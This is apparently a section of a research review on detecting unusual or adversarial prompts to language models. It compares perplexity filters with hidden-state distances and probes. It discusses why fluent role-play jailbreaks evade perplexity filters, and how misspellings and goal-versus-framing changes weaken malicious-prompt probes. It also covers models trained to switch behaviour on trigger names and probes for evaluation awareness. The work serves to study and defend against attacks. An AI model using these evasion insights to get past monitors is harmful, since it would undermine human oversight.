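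For summaries, Hofmann and colleagues used the same kind of model as Ren and colleagues, and the results were closer. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.417 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with Ren and colleagues' 0.424.

### Adding the two scores

If perplexity and internal distance measured exactly the same thing, combining them would gain nothing. Ren and colleagues tested a simple combination, the sum of percentile ranks:

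combined score = percentile of perplexity + percentile of internal distance

Percentiles put the two scores on the same scale. A text at the 90th percentile for perplexity and the 30th for distance has a total of 120, the same as a text at the 60th percentile for both.

They used the sum to predict the quality of a model's output, not to detect unusual inputs. They asked three people to rate each of 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each score and the median rating. A higher value means the score better predicts which summaries people will dislike.

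| Source | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis, summary | Sum of percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit stories | 0.081 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.068 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

With only 100 summaries per source, a correlation below about 0.13 could easily be due to chance. Even so, the two scores follow opposite trends as the source becomes less familiar. Perplexity predicts quality best on familiar articles and then loses its value, while the internal distance starts with almost no value and becomes more useful.

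The sum of the perplexity score and the internal distance predicts better than either score alone on the four sources together. This improvement could come from averaging, which reduces noise even when two scores measure the same thing, so the opposite trends are better evidence that the scores carry different information. On the strangest sources, the sum predicts worse than the internal distance alone because the perplexity score is nearly useless there.

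For translation, with quality measured automatically instead of by human ratings, the sum again correlated with quality more strongly than either score alone. Across all the collections, the correlation was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.195 for relative Mahalanobis distance on the source sentence, and 0.361 for their sum.

For summaries, a weighted combination did little better than the plain sum. When Ren and colleagues fitted the weights on a tenth of the data, the correlation rose from 0.415 to 0.422.

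### Perplexity of the input text

Most of the results so far come from kinds of model that predate today's chat models. Hofmann and colleagues also ran a test closer to scoring a prompt, using Pythia-160M, a small model that reads left to right and predicts the next token, as most chat models do. The model generated no text in this test, so its perplexity and hidden states both describe the input.

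The normal texts came from the Pile, the large collection Pythia was trained on, and the unfamiliar texts came from five other sources. The last column of the table shows results for AP-OOD, the researchers' own method, which uses a different rule for combining tokens.

| Source | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
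| Articles on long Covid | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

Perplexity detects unfamiliar text better than plain Mahalanobis distance on every source except the annual reports. The result was the opposite for the news summariser, where the internal score was far ahead. So the advantage of internal scores over perplexity doesn't hold for every model and every way of computing the scores.

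The two scores partly agree on which sources are unusual. With either score, Twitter posts are easy to detect and annual reports are hard. The scores differ most on 4chan posts, which are somewhat unusual by perplexity but more normal than the Pile itself by Mahalanobis distance.

AP-OOD shows that this disagreement comes at least partly from how the experimenter combines the tokens. Plain Mahalanobis distance averages the hidden states of all the tokens, so unusual values can cancel out. The squared distance is a sum over directions:

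d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ − wⱼ · μ)²

where z̄ is the average hidden state of the text, μ is the average for the reference set, and each wⱼ is a direction, already scaled for how much the reference set varies along it. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one for each direction. The weight of token s is

exp(β wⱼ · zₛ) ÷ Σₜ exp(β wⱼ · zₜ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. Tokens that lie far along the direction therefore count for more. When β is 0, every token counts equally and the formula can reduce to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

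If two tokens have values of 5 and −5 along some direction, the values cancel out and their plain average is 0. With β at 0.5, the first token gets 99.3% of the weight, so the weighted average is 4.9.

AP-OOD learns its directions from normal texts alone. Training minimizes those texts' distances, while a penalty keeps the directions from shrinking to zero.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of the weighting on the news summariser by changing only β and retraining the method each time. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.668 with β at 0 and 0.978 with β at 0.25. The articles and their hidden states were the same in both cases, so the hidden states already contained the signal, and the plain average used when β is 0 had obscured it.

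The researchers examined the weights on generated summaries and found it hard to trace a summary's oddness to one token or a small group of tokens.

AP-OOD's lead over perplexity also shrinks at a strict threshold. On Pythia, with thresholds that flagged 5% of normal texts, AP-OOD caught 44% of the unfamiliar texts on average, perplexity caught 41%, and Mahalanobis distance caught 24%. On 4chan posts, AP-OOD caught only 12% and perplexity caught 27%, even though AP-OOD had a much higher AUROC there.

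Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and its developers did not train it to chat. Hofmann and colleagues mention several obstacles to running the same test on large models. Developers often keep the training data private, so experimenters can't easily sample normal text for the model. The data is also so broad that text from outside it is hard to find. And training happens in several stages on different kinds of data, so it isn't obvious which stage should define normal text.

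## Adversarial prompts, unreadable and fluent

Nearly all the texts compared so far were written by people for other people to read. Attack programs instead search for any string that has the effect the attacker wants on a model, and the result is often gibberish. Other jailbreaks are fluent and read like ordinary requests.

Gibberish prompts should look unusual when measured by word probabilities. They should also look unusual when measured by the model's hidden states, unless those states resemble the ones produced by the normal request the gibberish imitates. Fluent jailbreaks should look ordinary by word probabilities, so measuring hidden states helps detect them only if those states contain information that the probabilities don't.

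### Gibberish that works like a normal request

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied harmless gibberish. They took ordinary prompts, such as "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website", and ran a program to find, for each one, an unreadable string that makes the model respond in much the same way. They used 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, plus a small model they trained on simple children's stories.

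To measure how alike two prompts are in effect, they sampled continuations d₁, …, dₙ that the model writes after the natural prompt p*. They then compared the probability of each continuation after p* with its probability after the gibberish prompt p:

difference = average of [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

The difference is 0 if the two prompts have the same effect. Melamed and colleagues kept pairs with a difference of 10 or less. At a difference of 10, a whole continuation is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable after the natural prompt. If the continuation is 50 tokens long, each token is on average only about 1.2 times as probable.

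The gibberish is clearly unusual as text. For the two models whose training data the researchers could examine, it used rarer tokens than the natural prompts did. It also spread its use more evenly across tokens, whereas natural text repeats a few words such as "the" very often. The researchers measured this evenness with the entropy of the token frequencies, scaled so that 1 means every token is equally common. For the story model, it was 0.71 for natural prompts and 0.90 for gibberish. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.80 and 0.93.

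Most of these tokens hardly affect the model's response. When the researchers removed tokens one at a time, one token had a much larger effect than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark. In one 20-token gibberish prompt, removing the final full stop changed the model's behaviour by 16.2 on the scale above, while removing the next most influential tokens changed it by 2.8 and 0.7. A surface score counts how unusual every token is, so a prompt can score high mostly because of tokens that barely affect the reply.

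Natural prompts are also sensitive to punctuation. Removing the full stop from the ordinary sentence that this gibberish imitates changed the model's behaviour by 14.8.

### Similar predictions, different hidden states

The gibberish also looks different inside the model. Melamed and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each prompt and ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between natural prompts and gibberish. A probe trained on only the highest-ranked neurons distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, even when it used very few neurons.

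In a baseline test, similar probes did little better than guessing at telling natural prompts from other natural prompts, as expected. They did equally badly at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones, which is harder to explain. In *Talking Nonsense*, by contrast, random tokens formed their own cluster in LLaMA2-7B. Perhaps the probes detect something that optimisation adds to a prompt rather than gibberish in general, but the two studies used different models and methods, so this is only a guess.

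The neurons that distinguish gibberish prompts from natural ones may have little to do with why the gibberish works. Melamed and colleagues set the highest-ranked of these neurons to zero and counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. In most layers, this changed the predictions about as much for natural prompts as for gibberish.

They also used the logit lens to find the layers at which the two kinds of prompt differ. This method applies the model's final conversion step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which gives the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. In the instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, the predictions for each pair were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, which lack this training, the predictions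 tended to differ more in the early layers.

The convergence in the final layers is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers selected gibberish that produces similar output. The early similarity may be partly due to punctuation, since natural prompts and their gibberish versions often end in similar marks and the logit lens was applied only to the last token. So the divergence in the middle layers is the most informative part of the pattern. In those layers, the model apparently processes the gibberish differently from a normal request, even though it ends up with similar predictions.

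These results don't show how an internal score would perform, because the probe learned from labelled gibberish which neurons to examine.

### An early test of whether similar inputs have similar insides

An older study comes closer to correlating how unusual prompts look with how unusual they are inside the model. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) tested two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on filling in facts such as which continent an island belongs to. It compared prompts written by people with five-token prompts found by a program.

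The machine-made prompts had much higher perplexity than the human prompts, averaging 40,900 versus 600 in the smaller model and 30,300 versus 400 in the larger one. They also worked better, raising accuracy from 29.5% to 43.4% in the smaller model and from 28.8% to 46.1% in the larger one. High perplexity therefore did not mean that the models would handle a prompt badly.

Kervadec and colleagues measured how much two prompts overlap in the neurons they activate. They then checked whether this overlap was greater when the model assigned similar vectors to the prompts' tokens before the first layer.

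| Prompts compared | Correlation in OPT-350m | Correlation in OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Two human prompts | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Two machine-made prompts | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| One of each | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Input similarity is a good guide to what happens inside the model when prompts are of the same kind, but a poor one when comparing a human prompt with a machine-made one. Part of the drop may be statistical, since prompts of different kinds may all be about equally dissimilar, and a correlation tends to be lower when the values vary less. Input similarity also differs from perplexity and other surface scores.

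Activation overlap also did not predict whether a human prompt and a machine-made one would give the same answers. The correlation was 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one, compared with 0.66 and 0.60 for pairs of human prompts. This agrees with the later finding that a model can produce similar output through different internal processes. Both models are small and old, and overlap between the two kinds of prompt tended to be higher in the larger one, so the contrast may be weaker in current models.

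### Fluent jailbreaks and the silent perplexity filter

Fluent jailbreaks lack the rare tokens that make gibberish easy to detect. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, used jailbreaks that rely on role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and its perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records. The audit drew the jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and gave them to six models with between 14 billion and 35 billion parameters.

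The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five thresholds, so the 346 successful jailbreaks amount to about 69 per threshold. With no detections among 3,000 independent prompts, one could be 95% confident that the filter catches fewer than 0.1% of such jailbreaks. With 100 prompts, the limit is about 3%, so the evidence is weaker, though the conclusion is much the same.

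The choice of prompts also partly determines the result. The researchers define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, which a perplexity filter should miss. The zero therefore mainly confirms that such jailbreaks are easy to find in public. The researchers also claim that the jailbreaks score below the average for harmless text, but they did not run the perplexity filter on harmless prompts to check.

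The defence still filtered out 803 of the records (26.8%) under a separate rule based on a token ratio, although their perplexity never crossed a threshold. Jailbreaks succeeded in 11.5% of records with the defence and 13.3% without it, so the rule made little difference overall.

Whether a prompt succeeded depended heavily on the model. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. If a separate model computes the perplexity, a prompt gets the same score whichever model answers it, so the score can't predict which models will comply. An internal score could in principle predict this because it comes from the model that answers, but the audit did not test one.

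### A classifier trained on jailbreaks

Detectors that use a model's hidden states can find fluent jailbreaks, and the best evidence comes from classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained such classifiers on the hidden states of eight models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-J. The jailbreaks were mostly persona and role-play prompts, and none used optimised suffixes.

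For each layer, they stacked the hidden states of all the prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers, where X[n, t, j] is the j-th number in the hidden state of token t in prompt n. They then approximated the block by a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X[n, t, j] ≈ Σᵣ a[n, r] × b[t, r] × c[j, r]

where r runs from 1 to 20. This is a tensor decomposition, which works like a summary. Each prompt n is reduced to the 20 numbers a[n, 1], …, a[n, 20], and a small classifier learns from these whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

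The classifiers had high F1 scores on all eight models, meaning they missed few jailbreaks and raised few false alarms. The hidden states reliably distinguished these fluent jailbreaks from the harmless prompts in the same dataset, even in the early layers. A classifier trained on the text alone might also do well, so the study doesn't show that hidden states are needed for this.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used their classifiers to disrupt jailbreaks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed and made it skip any layer where the classifier assigned a jailbreak probability above 70%. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a suitable reply.

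These two figures measure the replies after the intervention, not how often jailbreaks were detected, and a broken or incoherent reply to a jailbreak counted as a success for the intervention. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona prompts that repeated their instructions throughout the text. The researchers suggest that others spread their influence over many layers without exceeding the threshold at any single layer.

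The test prompts came from the same public collection as the training set's jailbreaks, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks in a new style.

### Why a classifier can succeed where a distance fails

In the same study, the average size of the hidden states was broadly similar for jailbreaks and harmless prompts, especially in Llama and Mistral, with small differences only at particular layers and token positions. A trained classifier can use a small, consistent difference that barely changes a prompt's overall distance from normal text.

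Suppose hidden states have 100 independent directions, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal prompts. Jailbreaks have the same distribution, except that they are shifted by 3 in one direction. A probe that has learned this direction has an AUROC of about 0.98.

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations along all 100 directions. For normal prompts, it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The shift adds 3² = 9 to the average, which is less than one standard deviation, so the AUROC is only about 0.67. With 4,096 directions, as in Llama-3-8B, the shift still adds 9, but the standard deviation grows to about 91 and the AUROC falls to about 0.53.

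The distance does better than the probe on an unfamiliar attack. If a new jailbreak is shifted by 3 in a different direction, the probe does no better than chance, while the distance still has an AUROC of 0.67 with 100 directions. An unsupervised internal score can detect many kinds of oddity, but less reliably than a probe detects the kinds it was trained on.

Real jailbreaks must often move the hidden states more than this example assumes. Min and colleagues' method, which was not trained on jailbreaks, caught most prompts from one role-play family, so some fluent jailbreaks do look unusual inside a model. But the probe did better in Chen and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the gap between the two approaches persists in practice.

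### Entropy inside the model

Another way to look for harmful prompts is to measure the model's uncertainty at intermediate layers. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every token of a prompt, at eight layers of each model. They then checked whether the entropy rises or falls over the prompt.

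They measured the trend in two main ways. Monotonicity is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Kendall's τ, the rank correlation introduced earlier, compares every pair of tokens. Suppose entropy typically falls in harmful prompts, and the entropies at four tokens are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3. Two of the three steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.67. Five of the six pairs go down and one goes up, so τ is (1 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.67.

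This method needs no training, but it isn't fully unsupervised. The researchers needed labelled examples to learn that the harmful direction is downward in Llama and Qwen3 and upward in Gemma. The method also isn't an internal score as defined here, because it doesn't measure distance from a reference set.

The harmful prompts came from three standard collections. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any of these prompts got a harmful answer, so the test is more about recognising harmful requests than catching working jailbreaks. The harmless prompts came first from two general collections, and then from JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in topic and phrasing. One of them asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste.

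The table gives average AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model. The researchers chose this depth because it did best on average across the three models, and that choice slightly favours the method.

| Model | Monotonicity, general prompts | Monotonicity, JailbreakBench | Kendall's τ, general prompts | Kendall's τ, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 | 0.798 | 0.351 |
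| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 | 0.752 | 0.417 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 | 0.796 | 0.320 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the collapse on JailbreakBench to overlap between its harmless and harmful prompts. But overlap alone would bring the AUROC to about 0.5. A value of 0.35 means the detector usually rates a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a harmful one. For Llama on the harmful collection StrongREJECT, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.090, so it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, but in the wrong direction.

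The trend must therefore depend on some property that harmful requests share with JailbreakBench's harmless ones and that also varies between the harmful collections. The researchers conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They list prompt length among the things that affect entropy, and leave a comparison with length, wording and perplexity to future work.

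### Is the signal really in the middle layers?

Nikolenko and colleagues also conclude that simple averages of entropy carry little signal and that the useful information is concentrated in intermediate layers. Their detailed results on the general prompts support this only in part:

| Model | Monotonicity, about 69% depth | Average entropy, about 69% depth | Average entropy, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
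| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.663 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.861 | 0.919 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

On Llama and Qwen3, the AUROC is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher for the entropy trend at an intermediate layer than for the average entropy at the final layer. The final layer's entropy comes from the model's ordinary output probabilities, so anyone who can see those probabilities can compute it without reading the hidden states.

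Monotonicity isn't especially concentrated in the middle of these models either. In Llama, its AUROC was 0.931 at layer 4, near the start, and 0.865 at the last layer. In Qwen3, it stayed between 0.929 and 0.944 from layer 10 to the end. Gemma fits the claim better, with 0.759 at layer 19 and 0.567 at the last layer. Gemma's hidden states seem to hold information that has partly disappeared from the output.

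Two of the three models are base versions, without safety training. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may process them differently, and Nikolenko and colleagues also leave that test to later work.

### Ordinary text that triggers a trained-in change

Some prompts are neither gibberish nor jailbreaks but still make a model behave abnormally because of something it learned in training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (the study that fitted a separate mean and variance at each layer) deliberately trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to behave this way. It trained them to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

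A name like Bob is ordinary text, so a surface score such as perplexity should change little, though the study did not measure it. The experimenters fitted their anomaly detectors only to easy questions with four Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve new Alice-like names and twelve new Bob-like names. Every test question was harder and used a new name, so a good detector had to ignore both differences and react only to the change in behaviour.

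For each model, the table shows the AUROC averaged over detectors and the best AUROC that any detector reached.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
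| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The best detector is nearly perfect on arithmetic. On the other tasks, detection ranges from very good to no better than guessing. The best figures are optimistic because the experimenters needed the labels to identify the best detector, and a developer facing a new anomaly would not have them.

Some of the failures have explanations that do not count against the detection method. Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere and science test questions, so there was no change in behaviour to detect. Also, over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so nearly every test question differed from the reference set in a way that had nothing to do with the names. Among the population questions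 with Alice-like names, the answer was likewise "true" for all the easy ones and for none of the hard ones.

Llama's result on sentiment is harder to explain. The average detector performed close to chance, even though the model had learned the faulty behaviour and its answers did not shift as drastically between easy and hard questions. So a real change in behaviour doesn't always make the hidden states look unusual to these detectors.

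### Different detectors, similar successes

Most detectors that use hidden states succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The local outlier factor measures how sparse the region around a point is compared with the regions around its nearest neighbours. Its AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers.

Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active in the reference set. On Llama, the count did about as well as Mahalanobis distance on average (AUROC 0.737 versus 0.741). Rare features, which Chen and colleagues' FreqMask-KM leaves out, can therefore help detect anomalies, at least of this kind.

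These correlations compare overall performance on each task, so they don't prove that the detectors flag the same prompts. But they suggest that if one distance fails on a task, switching to another is unlikely to help.

A detector based on attribution was less closely related, with a correlation of 0.60. Attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its internal activity were altered. This detector sometimes did modestly better than chance where the distances did not, but a simple combination of attribution and distances did not improve the results.

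Access to the test prompts helped more, even without labels. One method finds directions in which the test prompts vary more than the reference set does, and gives them extra weight. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. If many anomalies shift the hidden states the same way, they increase the variance in that direction, so the method can find it without labels. But a developer has to collect a batch of anomalies first, so the method can't help detect the first one.

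### Behaviour or just a name?

Some of the good results don't show that the detectors picked up a change in behaviour. On modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), Mistral's answers hardly depended on the name, yet the detectors still distinguished the two groups of prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.878.

The study also split the questions by whether the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better when the answers matched (AUROC 0.828 on Mistral) than when they differed (0.790), so the detector wasn't simply detecting wrong answers. It may have detected the use of the faulty rule, even when that rule gave the right answer, or it may have detected the kind of name.

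An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". With the larger sets of names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did no better on any task except modular addition, and it did much worse on many. At least part of the original success apparently came from a single word in the prompt.

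## Telling an internal signal from a surface cue

A hidden state encodes a prompt's length, language, formatting and individual words as well as its meaning, so an internal score may detect something that anyone could have measured in the text, such as the names in that experiment. The false alarms on Swahili conversations came from the language, and the internal score largely followed word frequency in the lower layers of some older models.

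An internal score can seem to detect unusual text when it mostly tracks length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) tested an internal distance score on spam and got an AUROC of 0.919. When it compared only normal and anomalous texts of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, close to chance, so nearly all of the score's success came from length or something correlated with it.

Hidden states also reveal which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained a classifier to identify the dataset from a single hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time, or 96.6% with sparse-autoencoder features. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

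Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector can classify their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. When Fomin trained and tested a probe on different prompts from the same datasets, its AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC was 0.912, and the probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in one of the datasets.

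### The 2025 study of probes for harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what such probes learn, using seven chat models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Its input was the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. On harmful prompts from two other datasets, they detected between 0% and 43.4%, depending on the model and the training data. They labelled 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts correctly, so their main error on unfamiliar prompts was to label harmful ones as harmless.

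Wang and colleagues then checked whether the original test needed hidden states at all. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which sees only the text and adds up the evidence from each n-gram w:

score = log [P(harmful) ÷ P(harmless)] + Σ log [p(w | harmful) ÷ p(w | harmless)]

If "steal" is 20 times as common in the harmful examples as in the harmless ones, it adds log 20, or about 3. A word that is equally common in both adds nothing. This simple method had an accuracy between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most pairs of datasets. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a probe understands harm. (It doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words either, since two methods can pass an easy test in different ways.)

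A more direct experiment removed the harm from each prompt but kept the phrasing. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous parts with harmless words, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to harm should classify these prompts as harmless, but the probes classified 63% to 92% of them as harmful, depending on the model and datasets.

The researchers next asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the cleaned prompts, changing how they were phrased as instructions but not what they asked for. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that the probes wrongly flagged:

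| Model | Source of the original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The drop suggests that the probes had learned an instruction pattern common in the harmful datasets. They also reacted to trigger words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

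The cleaning step probably left some prompts in odd English, because the researchers told GPT-4o to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words. One of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing may have removed that oddness along with the instruction pattern.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested, so the probes had missed information that the models could use.

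### Choosing examples that rule out the shortcut

Probes may learn shortcuts because shortcuts are enough to separate their training examples. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with probes meant to distinguish tests of the model from requests by real users. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose.

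Devbunova first matched the benchmark questions and chat messages for length, because their medians were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the original requests in a formal tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

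A new probe, trained on tests and user requests in both formats, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This is encouraging, but its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets. Ruling that out would require testing it on prompts from datasets it had not seen.

### What carries over to distances

These experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Devbunova used supervised probes, so their error rates don't apply to unsupervised internal scores such as Mahalanobis distance. That distance isn't fitted to harmful examples, so it can't reflect a learned association between a particular phrase and harm.

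A distance score counts any difference from the reference set, including differences in length or format, because it has no labels marking which ones to ignore. In two-dimensional plots by Wang and colleagues, the cleaned prompts lay close to the harmful originals. If the full hidden states are arranged the same way, both groups would get similar scores for distance from ordinary instructions. The spam result is stronger evidence because it comes from an actual distance score.

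The problem with test design applies here too. If the normal prompts come from one source and the anomalous ones from another, any difference between the sources can produce a high AUROC for a distance measure.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a prompt's goal (what it asks for) from its framing (how it asks). Someone who wants to know how to cheat in an online exam could ask directly or request a film scene in which a character explains it. Some jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change only the framing.

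The researchers used GPT-4.1 to build a collection of 6,269 prompts, many of which share a goal but not a framing, or a framing but not a goal. They then trained a small network to turn each hidden state into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing. It also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires them to jointly reconstruct the hidden state.

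To check the separation, they used η² (eta squared), the share of a vector's variation that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

A perfect goal vector would have an η² of 1 when the prompts are grouped by goal.

| Model | Goal vector, grouped by goal | Goal vector, grouped by framing | Framing vector, grouped by framing | Framing vector, grouped by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
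| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Each vector is more closely related to its own factor, but the separation is only partial. In Llama, the goal explains almost as much of the framing vector as the framing does. (With many groups, η² is above zero even by chance, which makes the smaller values hard to interpret.)

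Farzam and colleagues also computed an internal score from the framing vector, using about 1,200 harmless prompts as the reference set. The score is a variant of Mahalanobis distance that ignores the directions in which harmless framings vary most. Across eight models, it classified prompts with 58% to 82% accuracy at the last layer. At a layer chosen using harmful examples, its accuracy was 74% to 94%, compared with 59% to 75% for an existing detector.

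A film-scene framing also changes a prompt's length and vocabulary, so a score that changes with the framing may reflect only those surface features. The paired prompts are more useful here because they show whether a score changes with the goal or with the framing. The answer may depend on the layer, since the goal and framing signals in Llama-2-7B were strongest at different layers.

### Misspelled prompts

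Typos usually change a prompt's text without changing what the person wants. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested how typos affect probes that detect malicious prompts. All three work for Zenity, a security company that uses such probes, so they have a commercial interest in the problem and their proposed fix.

Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* reports that hitting a neighbouring key, as in "passwird", rotated the hidden state at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average across three models. It compares this with 34.6°, the typical angle between two unrelated prompts. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the typo changes the token being measured, while the 34.6° was measured at the end of the message, where every prompt has the same token. At that end token, a typo ten tokens earlier caused a rotation of only 4.7°. Typos closer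 to the end had more effect, and "What is the capital of Crance?" differed from the correctly spelled question by 44.2°.

The researchers then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each message, mostly near the end. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe that read only the end token caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%, though its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. Probes that used every token lost at most 0.5 percentage points. The proposed fix is to add a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and retrain the end-token probe to read the end of that passage. This reduced the probe's loss to 0.6 points.

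David and colleagues also checked whether the typos preserved the meaning. Another model compared 594 pairs of replies and judged that the answering model had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of them. But only 76.6% of the replies were equivalent, and most of the differences came from a harsher test that misspelled every second word, so heavy misspelling changes more than the wording.

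The study did not test a distance, but one based on a single token's hidden state would probably have the same weakness. Misspelling a prompt would also raise its perplexity, so both scores could be high even though the prompt's meaning is ordinary.

### Measuring the relation with matched pairs

A developer can measure how the two scores are related on a particular model. The best place to start is with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect:

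| What changes | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "How do I reset my password?" | "What are the steps for choosing a new password?" |
| Spelling | "How do I reset my password?" | "How do I reset my passwird?" |
| Meaning | "Write a letter accepting the job offer" | "Write a letter declining the job offer" |

The versions that differ in meaning should have similar lengths, word frequencies and perplexities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic that differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or real use. Those pairs were enough to build a probe, but a developer would need many more to estimate how scores vary across different kinds of prompt.

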